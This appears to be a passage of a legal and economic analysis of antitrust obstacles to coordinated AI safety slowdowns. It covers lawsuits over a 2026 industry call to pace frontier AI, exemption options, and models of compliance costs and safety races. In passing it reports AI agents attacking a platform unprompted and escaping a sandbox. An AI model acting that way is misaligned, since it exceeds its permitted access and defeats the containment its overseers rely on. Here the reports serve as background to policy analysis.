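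Felstead considers two legislative changes. The first would expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that joint research is judged under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, rather than three times that amount, for participants who notify the authorities. The Act already covers much joint testing, but it excludes agreements that restrict what participants sell. He would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to defined dangers and are transparent, temporary and open to review.

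The second would copy the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute drafted a similar exemption in 2025 for sharing "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. Felstead sees considerable merit in it. The cybersecurity law is an unstable model, though, because Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and revived it only briefly the following month.

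The agencies could act without Congress. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead suggests new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research. The old safe harbours would have helped little, because they generally covered only collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent or, for research, those facing at least three independent rival efforts. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Neither guidelines nor a review would stop private plaintiffs from suing.

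The reforms that seem easiest to adopt would cover the cooperation that least needs protection, such as sharing attack reports, which is probably lawful already. A coordinated pause most needs an exemption, but it is also the agreement most likely to harm customers and help the companies that make it.

### Safety as a pretext for exclusion

Companies have often invoked safety to keep rivals out of a market. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the maker of a gas burner alleged that an industry association had refused to approve its product after tests that its competitors influenced. Gas utilities then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Supreme Court held that such a boycott, if proved, would be illegal per se.

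In *Allied Tube* (1988), steel companies feared competition from plastic tubing for electrical wires. They recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against adding plastic tubing to its model electrical code, which many governments adopted as law. The proposal failed by four votes. The steel companies claimed the antitrust protection given to petitioning the government, but the Court refused it because they had distorted a private standard-setting process in which they had an economic interest.

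Developers could abuse a safety test for AI models in the same way. The largest developers have the most staff to send to a standards committee, and they could choose tests that suit their models or require safeguards that open-weight developers cannot guarantee after release. Brundage and colleagues, many of whom worked at AI companies, warned that developers should not use cooperation on trustworthy AI as cover for practices that harm consumers.

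Open membership, an independent testing body, and a right for excluded companies to sue would reduce this risk. The Law Reform Institute's draft would weaken that right to sue. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct that the exemption covers, but an excluded rival could not claim damages because the conduct would no longer violate antitrust law. Private damages mattered in *Hydrolevel* (1982), where an executive of a leading maker of boiler safety devices had helped an engineering society draft a letter that cast doubt on a competitor's product. The competitor had gone out of business by the time it won its case against the society.

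## The 2026 call to slow down and the lawsuits on both sides of it

The rules on safety agreements between rivals come from cases about engineers, carmakers and steel tubing, but since September 2026 there has also been a case about frontier AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for the industry to slow down, and leaders of three competitors agreed with him the same day. Six days later, subscribers sued all four companies. In November, a group of nonprofits sued the four companies and Meta for continuing to develop their most advanced models.

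### The essay of 12 September and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that summer without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

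He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to this immediately. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He wanted democratic governments to seek cooperation with authoritarian ones. He ruled out a halt to training and aimed instead to gain perhaps a year or two for safety work before models reached critical levels of capability.

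The coordination between developers raises antitrust issues, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of it would be "legally challenging". He wrote that the government would not have to join the talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The table lists the essay and the public statements that followed. The times on 12 September are in US Eastern time and come from *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The last two statements appear in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

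| Date | Speaker | Statement | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September, 10 a.m. | Amodei, Anthropic | Developers should coordinate on standards and pace | Outside evaluators at Anthropic |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | None |
| 12.30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "we need to pace the frontier" | None |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the details "need working through" | None |
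| 14 September | Altman | OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation | To begin work on giving people confidence in safety |
| 15 September | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief | OpenAI had already worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | Joint work already under way |

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Antitrust law allows each company to slow down on its own, but a developer that does so alone may lose customers to the others. Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good safety argument for coordination, but a plaintiff could cite the phrase as evidence of a motive to collude.

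### What the subscribers allege

Four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers to those services in the United States. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google breached section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products. They seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

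According to Stan, the plaintiffs take all their facts from executives' public statements and press reports. They have no leaked emails or witness from inside the alleged cartel, the evidence antitrust plaintiffs usually look for. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", in which the essay was an offer that the other companies accepted.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they have little need to, because sincere concern for the public is not a defence under *Professional Engineers*. Fortune reports that they also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The suit therefore does not challenge the companies' protected right to petition the government. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, presents the case as a safety measure, arguing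 that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control how safe it is.

### Agreement or parallel conduct

Companies that make the same choice separately do not violate section 1. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit against regional telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories, because each could have had its own reasons for doing so. The plaintiffs in *Buist* therefore need facts that suggest an agreement, not just four similar opinions.

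An older case helps them. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court found an unlawful conspiracy without proof that they had spoken to one another, because each knew that the others had received the same invitation. Amodei's essay was open to everyone, and each of the other three leaders responded by naming it or referring to its proposals.

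The distributors, however, had received a specific demand and changed their contracts to meet it. The four statements of 12 September did not specify how much any company would slow down, when it would start or how the others would know. Berkowitz made a similar point the next morning, when he wondered whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant. Musk's three words are the weakest evidence of all, and Lehane did not name SpaceXAI among the companies that had been working together.

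Public statements can still help a case survive a motion to dismiss. In 2015 passengers sued the four largest American airlines for limiting the number of seats they offered, based partly on executives' remarks to investors about "capacity discipline". A federal judge let the case proceed in 2016, and Southwest and American later settled for $15 million and $45 million. But the airlines' seat numbers were public, and the plaintiffs in *Buist* would need comparable evidence that the four developers changed their plans.

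Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, since it describes contact between competitors and not just comments about an essay. Its value depends on whether the companies spent those weeks discussing testing methods, which would be ordinary safety cooperation, or release dates, which would be close to what the plaintiffs allege. Altman's statement of 14 September is also ambiguous. He said that OpenAI could "begin the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption, but a company can give people more confidence in its models without delaying their release.

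An earlier offer by Anthropic fits the plaintiffs' theory better than most of what they quote from September. In an essay on recursive self-improvement, the company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if its closest competitors did the same "in a verifiable manner". An analysis on Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, describes this as a market leader offering to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors did too. Courts treat conduct as a sign of agreement when it makes commercial sense only if rivals join in. But an offer is not an agreement, and Anthropic made this one conditional on a verification system that did not yet exist.

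The plaintiffs also argue that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Amodei wrote that a waiver would be necessary, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request as proof that the companies understood their conduct as coordination, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. The inference from the request is weak, because a careful company asks about the law before it acts, and treating the question as an admission would discourage companies from asking. The request was also partly a petition to the government. The First Amendment protects petitioning, but in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) the Supreme Court allowed judges to admit lobbying as evidence of the purpose behind other conduct.

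If the court finds only an invitation to collude, the subscribers lose. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for inviting a rival to collude, but it does so under a statute that private plaintiffs cannot use. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts whose chief executive had used a call with investors to signal terms for ending a price war.

### Which test would apply

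The plaintiffs would prefer the per se rule, and they can argue that an agreement to improve products more slowly effectively restricts output.

In the closest American precedent, the Justice Department sued the country's four largest carmakers and their trade association in 1969, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled that year without admitting anything, so no court decided which test applied to an agreement to hold back a technology. The carmakers had allegedly delayed equipment that would protect the public, whereas Amodei wants to delay capabilities to protect it. The Sherman Act does not make that distinction, but a judge who is unsure whether to apply the per se rule might well take it into account.

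A court is more likely to use the rule of reason if the alleged agreement remains as vague as it looks in the public statements. The plaintiffs would then have to define a market, perhaps paid subscriptions to leading AI assistants, and show that the four companies together could harm it. The four have less power to give subscribers a worse deal if those subscribers can switch to a service that has not slowed. Amodei himself wrote that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese projects allows.

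### Whether subscribers have lost anything

Plaintiffs can recover damages only for an injury to their "business or property". The Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that consumers who overpay meet that requirement. The subscribers in *Buist* claim that the slowdown would reduce what they get for the same money, not that prices rose.

In the six days between the essay and the lawsuit, a subscriber who pays $20 a month paid about $4, and it is hard to believe that the agreement made any model worse or delayed its release in that time. To prove a later loss, the plaintiffs would have to show what the companies would otherwise have released and when. They would also have to separate the agreement's effect from each company's own reasons for delay. OpenAI soon had a reason that did not depend on its competitors. On 26 September, Fortune reported that the company was pausing training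 for a second time because its agents had again escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them.

The amounts could still be large. If an agreement made a $20-a-month subscription worth 5 per cent less for a year, each subscriber would lose $12, or $36 after tripling. A class of ten million subscribers could claim $360 million.

OpenAI may try to break up that class. Its consumer terms have long required American users to settle disputes individually through arbitration unless they opt out, and the Supreme Court has enforced such terms in antitrust cases even when an individual claim costs more to prove than it is worth. OpenAI could still remain in the case, because each member of an antitrust conspiracy is liable for all the harm the conspiracy causes. A Claude subscriber who never accepted OpenAI's terms could therefore try to recover from OpenAI.

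The claim for an injunction is easier to support, because the Clayton Act requires only a threatened loss. A court could forbid the four companies from coordinating on pace, but it probably wouldn't order any of them to train faster. Even if the subscribers won, Anthropic and the others could each still slow down independently.

The press had reported no ruling in the case by early December 2026. The companies would naturally start by moving to dismiss. The decision on that motion may matter more than the size of any damages, because if the case survives, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, including about the weeks of joint work that Lehane mentioned.

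### The suit against going on

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

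California's unfair competition law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act. It is much broader than the Sherman Act, and a plaintiff does not have to prove an agreement, market power or harm to competition. A court can order a company to stop a practice and return money it took, but cannot award damages.

Public Citizen must first show that it has the right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. A nonprofit can sometimes meet this requirement with its own expenses. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count, so the nonprofits would need to identify other work they had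 to do because of frontier AI development.

They would then have to show that the development is unfair. California courts have not settled on one test for this. Some weigh the harm of a practice against its usefulness, and others require a link to a policy the legislature has already adopted. The leaders' warnings are useful under the first test, since a company cannot easily dismiss a danger that its own chief executive has described. But the same executives describe large benefits. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A judge would have to compare a possible catastrophe with possible cures for diseases and a shift in military power, with little of the kind of evidence that courts are used to handling.

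The companies could argue that California already regulates them through its 2025 law on frontier AI, which does not forbid training. This is not a complete defence, because under *Cel-Tech* (1999) a company escapes the unfair competition law only if another law bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct, and a legislature that regulates an activity has not necessarily approved everything about it. A judge might be more receptive to the objection that the court should decline to hear the claim. California courts can do this when deciding an unfair competition claim would draw them into complex economic policy, as deciding whether to halt frontier AI development clearly would.

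The developers could satisfy both sets of plaintiffs if each decided independently to stop. The subscribers object to a joint decision to slow down, while the nonprofits object to the development itself. That would give the nonprofits what they want without creating an agreement for the subscribers to challenge. But none of the companies has much incentive to stop while the others continue.

A victory for Public Citizen would remove this problem among the five defendants, since an injunction would bind them all at once and obeying a court order is not a conspiracy. The injunction would not bind developers elsewhere. Settling would be riskier, because five competitors that promised each other to limit training could face another suit like *Buist*.

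### The case for an exemption

Amodei asked for a waiver, but American antitrust agencies have no general power to suspend the Sherman Act for an industry. Congress would normally have to create an exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that some senators had already tried to do so. The defence bill is attractive for this purpose because Congress passes one every year, even when other bills fail.

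An exemption for talks would be much easier to write than one for pacing. A second Lawfare article suggests modelling a law on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, an idea Felstead also favours. Such a law could cover reports of dangerous behaviour by models and perhaps much of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed over the summer, but it would not cover an agreed limit on the rate of progress. A new exemption also would not end *Buist* unless Congress made it retroactive.

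The Lawfare article argues that even a perceived risk of enforcement can deter cautious companies from cooperating. Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption is evidence against this, at least for the kind of work he had in mind. But *Buist* supports the argument, because the companies' lawyers now know that a few supportive social media posts can lead to a class action.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a *Washington Monthly* article, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and set out to describe how safety talks could work until Washington provides better leadership. Critics of corporate concentration have good reason to be suspicious, since industries have often cited safety to restrict competition. But "ruse" implies that the companies do not want what they say they want. Amodei asked for the exemption openly and committed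 Anthropic to outside evaluators whether or not he got it, which is at least some evidence of good faith.

Many antitrust specialists also oppose an exemption. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competing AI firms need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most resisted a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One wrote that industries have a long history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another feared that a law written now would soon be outdated. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope" in which competition rules gradually weaken.

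The Chamber chose the experts and wrote the summary, but it does not name the experts or say how many there were. The survey is therefore more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure of professional opinion. The Chamber did publish one answer that many of its members would dislike, from an expert who thinks the major developers have shown they lack the right incentives and wants the government to regulate AI in advance.

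### Guidance from the antitrust agencies

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had begun work on guidance before Amodei wrote his essay. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry on collaboration among competitors to help them decide what should replace the guidelines they withdrew in 2024. According to ProMarket, the inquiry highlighted emerging technologies and data sharing. The comment period ran from 23 February to 24 April, according to a submission by the Mercatus Center (2026), a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University.

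Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, hinted at its attitude to AI in April, five months before the call to slow down. He wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", as quoted in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). A department that wants both a larger industry and less collusion has two reasons to dislike a joint limit on progress.

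A business review letter from the department would suit the developers better than general guidelines. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended one, and one of them asked for "prompt (!)" replies. The department has committed to a short deadline before. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

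To get a letter, the developers would have to describe their plan in detail, including what triggers a delay, how long it lasts and who checks it. So far they have announced hardly any details about pace. A detailed plan would be useful for safety as well as for antitrust law, but if the department objected, future plaintiffs would have a written account of what the companies had hoped to agree on.

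Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins is more optimistic. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing procedures offer different degrees of protection and oversight. He is probably right about testing and threat reports, but none of the agencies' usual procedures would stop subscribers from suing over a joint slowdown.

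### Talks run by government

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 could provide something close to Amodei's waiver. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let competing suppliers coordinate on medical equipment.

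The conditions are strict. The president must find a direct threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that an agreement that restricted competition less would not achieve the purpose. Government officials sponsor and chair the meetings, and the antitrust agencies can monitor them. These rules would address much of the worry about secret deals between AI companies. It is less certain that the Act could support a limit on AI development, because governments have mostly used it to increase supply.

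It would also require a president who wanted a slowdown. Fortune reports that Donald Trump used social media to reject the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". An antitrust waiver is a different request, but an administration that sees no need to limit AI has little reason to help companies limit it together.

Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Basu (2026) summarised the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

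The accord gives the companies little antitrust protection, since a president's approval does not override the Sherman Act. It also creates little antitrust risk as long as each company does its own audits and makes its own release decisions. The Justice Department, which once investigated carmakers over their joint announcement with California, is unlikely to challenge a document signed with the president, though a private plaintiff might.

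### A legal duty to wait

A law requiring each developer to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem. In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further and ban the most advanced AI.

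On 16 September, two months before it went to court, Public Citizen joined Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and other groups in asking the Senate's leaders for legislation. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, they asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards and that independent auditors examine advanced models (ARI (2026)). They also wanted states to still be able to adopt stricter rules. These groups are closer to the lawyer for the *Buist* subscribers on who should set the limits than their opposing lawsuits suggest.

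By November, Amodei's second essay had also proposed legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier AI. One version of the speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would risk another suit under section 1 if they agreed on that delay among themselves, but subscribers would have no antitrust claim if Congress imposed the same delay.

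## Compliance costs, the number of developers and the race between them

A law that made every developer wait would avoid the antitrust problem, but complying with any safety or content rule costs money. If only the richest developers can afford to comply, customers have fewer developers to choose from, which competition law is meant to prevent. However, a smaller group of developers might race less recklessly. A rule that reduces their number therefore affects safety through both what it requires and how the remaining developers behave.

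### How a fixed cost limits the number of firms

Economists often start with a model of quantity competition that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, and let firms enter the market freely. Identical firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce. The price is p = a − bQ, where Q is total output, so it falls as the firms produce more. Each firm pays c for every unit it makes, plus a fixed cost F regardless of output.

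If each of n firms maximises its own profit, it produces (a − c)/(b(n + 1)), and the price exceeds the unit cost by (a − c)/(n + 1). The firm therefore earns (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²) before paying the fixed cost. New firms enter until these earnings only just cover F, which gives:

n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

Suppose that a − c = 100 and b = 1, and that a new rule raises F from 100 to 400.

| | F = 100 | F = 400 |
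|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 9 | 4 |
| Output per firm | 10 | 20 |
| Total output | 90 | 80 |
| Mark-up over unit cost | 10 | 20 |
| Value to customers beyond what they pay | 4,050 | 3,200 |

The four remaining firms are twice as large and charge twice the mark-up, but they make no extra profit because the higher mark-up only covers the higher fixed cost.

Having fewer firms can be better in this model. When F is 100, nine firms together spend 900 on fixed costs, much of it on duplicated work, and the total gain for customers and owners is 4,050. Four firms would produce the largest total gain, 4,400. But if a compliance cost is what reduces the number to four, those firms pay 1,600 in fixed costs and the total gain falls to 3,200. The rule then has to produce benefits outside the market, such as fewer accidents, that are worth at least the 850 lost.

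Frontier AI departs from the model in several ways, and the cost of training is probably the most important. Bruegel treats training as a fixed cost because a developer pays for it before anyone uses the AI system. Training can easily cost far more than compliance. According to surveys reported in ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies*, compliance with the EU's data protection law typically cost between $1.7 million for small and medium-sized companies and $70 million for large ones. For a developer that spends $10 billion on a computing system, another $70 million would raise its fixed cost by 0.7 per cent. In the model, that increase lowers the number of firms from nine by less than 0.04. For a start-up with a fixed cost of $1.7 million, another $1.7 million would double it. If all its competitors were in the same position, six of the nine firms would remain.

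Developers also choose how much to spend on training. The economist John Sutton showed in 1991 that when firms compete by spending on quality, a bigger market can lead to bigger budgets instead of more firms. More companies can survive for a while than the formula predicts, because AI models are not identical products and investors may fund a developer's losses for years. A rule may also increase demand if it makes customers trust the product more. In the example, a 10 per cent rise in a − c would offset a 21 per cent rise in F.

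### What happened after the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is the best-studied case of a costly rule for technology companies. It restricts the use of personal data and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018, visiting them as a French user would. They recorded which outside vendors each site used for advertising, hosting and measuring its audience. One week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15 per cent fewer vendors, and the vendor market was 17 per cent more concentrated. Websites tended to drop small vendors and keep Google and Facebook.

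By the end of the year both figures had returned to their earlier levels overall, though advertising vendors remained 6.3 per cent more concentrated. The recovery is hard to interpret because vendor use had been growing for years before the law, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to show how much it would have grown without the law. European regulators also issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore the law.

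Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found a similar increase in concentration. Google gained market share while most vendors lost it. Even sites with no European audience cut their connections to vendors.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, collected data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones arrived fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the missing apps were not just unpopular ones. The researchers estimated that, in the long run, users would lose about 32 per cent of the value they got from apps.

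France's data protection authority, CNIL, disputes how much of this the law caused. Its *GDPR* (2025) argues that the app results may reflect Google's own management of its store. Janßen and colleagues answer this well for new apps, because arrivals on Apple's store also fell by about half. But they have no comparison for apps that disappeared, so the figure of a third is less certain. CNIL also warns against applying results from advertising technology to the whole economy, and cites a study in which European technology firms lost only 2.1 per cent of their profits and none of their sales.

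There is more agreement that compliance is hardest for smaller firms. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, reviewed 31 studies and concluded that compliance costs fell disproportionately on them. A study sponsored by Amazon also found lower profits at small and medium-sized firms, according to MLex's *GDPR needs 'risk-based' changes to combat heavy economic burden, study finds* (2025). Amazon has an interest in that result, but CNIL, which does not, also accepts that large companies find the rules easier to meet.

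Most apps and many website vendors cost much less to build than a frontier model. The GDPR evidence is therefore a better guide to how AI rules might affect small companies that build products on someone else's model than to how they might affect OpenAI or Google.

### China's filing requirement

China regulates AI services before launch. The first draft of its generative AI rules, from April 2023, would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data and outputs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls that standard effectively impossible to meet. The government softened the rules that July after scholars and companies objected, but the technical standards that followed were still "highly burdensome".

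In China, a company must file a generative AI service with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers, describes the filing process. The company submits a security self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts to test the model before launch, and may have to retrain the model several times before they are satisfied. The lawyers expected the tests to focus on content, because the rules require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values".

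China had 1,245 filed generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to the latest count in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). There were 190 in August 2024 and 748 at the end of 2025, according to Bit Wise and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). China added 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Another 955 applications had only registered with local authorities, a lighter procedure for products that call a model already on file.

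These numbers make it hard to argue that checks before launch always leave a market with only a few services, but they do not show that the checks are cheap. The government publishes the successful filings but not the number of companies that gave up or are still revising their models, and nobody knows how many services China would have without the requirement. One company can also file several services, so the count overstates the number of developers. China's lighter route for applications is still sensible, because a small company does not have to repeat work the model's developer has already done.

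### Rules that only large companies must follow

The GDPR applies to companies of all sizes. Several later laws put the heaviest duties on the largest companies, such as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act and services with at least 45 million monthly EU users under the Digital Services Act. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its main duties for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train very large models.

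A duty of this kind can help smaller rivals. In the model above, with a − c = 100 and b = 1, two competing firms each produce about 33 units. If a rule raises only one firm's unit cost by 10, that firm's output falls to about 27 and its rival's rises to about 37. The rule that gatekeepers need consent to combine personal data works similarly, since other developers may be able to rely on their "legitimate interest" in using the data.

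Thresholds can also discourage growth. French firms take on extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and economists have found unusually many firms with 49. A chatbot company probably wouldn't turn away its 45-millionth user to avoid an audit, because each new user is too valuable. But it might keep a new product separate from its main one so that their users are not counted together.

For safety, the bigger weakness is that the number of users is a poor measure of danger. A small developer can train a model that helps people write malware, and a popular chatbot may be fairly harmless. The EU's AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The amount of computation is also an imperfect measure, but it at least relates to the model itself rather than to how many people use it.

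Exempting the developer of the underlying model can backfire too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer that invests in safety before specialists adapt its model for particular uses. A weak minimum standard that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe, because the general-purpose developer can invest less and leave the specialists to meet the standard. The risk is the same whether lawmakers regulate only the use of AI to protect small companies or to suit large developers.

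### Why more teams can mean more danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how the number of developers affects safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

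Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety.

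The results change if teams know their own capabilities or everyone's. The table applies the three formulas with e = 0.5. Cutting safety helps a team a great deal when µ is low, but capability matters more when µ is high.

| What each team knows | Risk at µ = 1, two teams | Risk at µ = 1, five teams | Risk at µ = 5, two teams | Risk at µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
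| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

Frontier developers publish many of their test results, so the last row is probably closest to their situation. In that case the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead allows more care. An order that gives competitors search data or access to phones could therefore narrow the leader's lead and make it less careful, if such access affects who is ahead in building models.

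Based on their model, Armstrong and colleagues also suggest encouraging teams to merge. Competition authorities would strongly resist this, because a fall in the number of leading competitors normally counts against a merger.

When the entry model and the race model are combined, a rule that cuts the number of developers from nine to four doubles the mark-up, but with µ = 1, e = 0.5 and no information about capabilities it also lowers the risk of disaster from 78 to 50 per cent. These figures are not forecasts. The race model assumes a single winner whose rivals' systems can do no harm, whereas several developers have released powerful models within months of each other. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, who can penalise a careless developer before anyone wins.

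### Newer models and an experiment

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a response to Amodei's September essay, finds that profit-maximising firms can slow down without an agreement or a regulator. In its model, a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily over time. Two equally capable firms both pause if they are not too far above the threshold, but race if they are well above it. Firms are more likely to slow down when safety research advances faster, disaster is more probable, or they care more about the future. The result is encouraging, but firms have a reason to act early, because competitors already far past the threshold keep racing.

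*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports, from related work, that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed, which supports Armstrong and colleagues. It also reports that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, but in their 2013 model, knowing more about rivals often makes the race more dangerous. The results probably differ because firms that meet repeatedly can use the information to check that a rival has slowed down, whereas a team in a single race learns only how close its rival is.

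*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. In each round, players choose a safe step, which moves them forward by 1, or an unsafe one, which moves them forward by 1.5 but increases the chance that they lose everything at the end. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the winner's prize far exceeds the earnings from each round. The paper reports that falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. This is a reason to worry about weak competitors as well as leaders, including a struggling developer that new rules have pushed close to failure.

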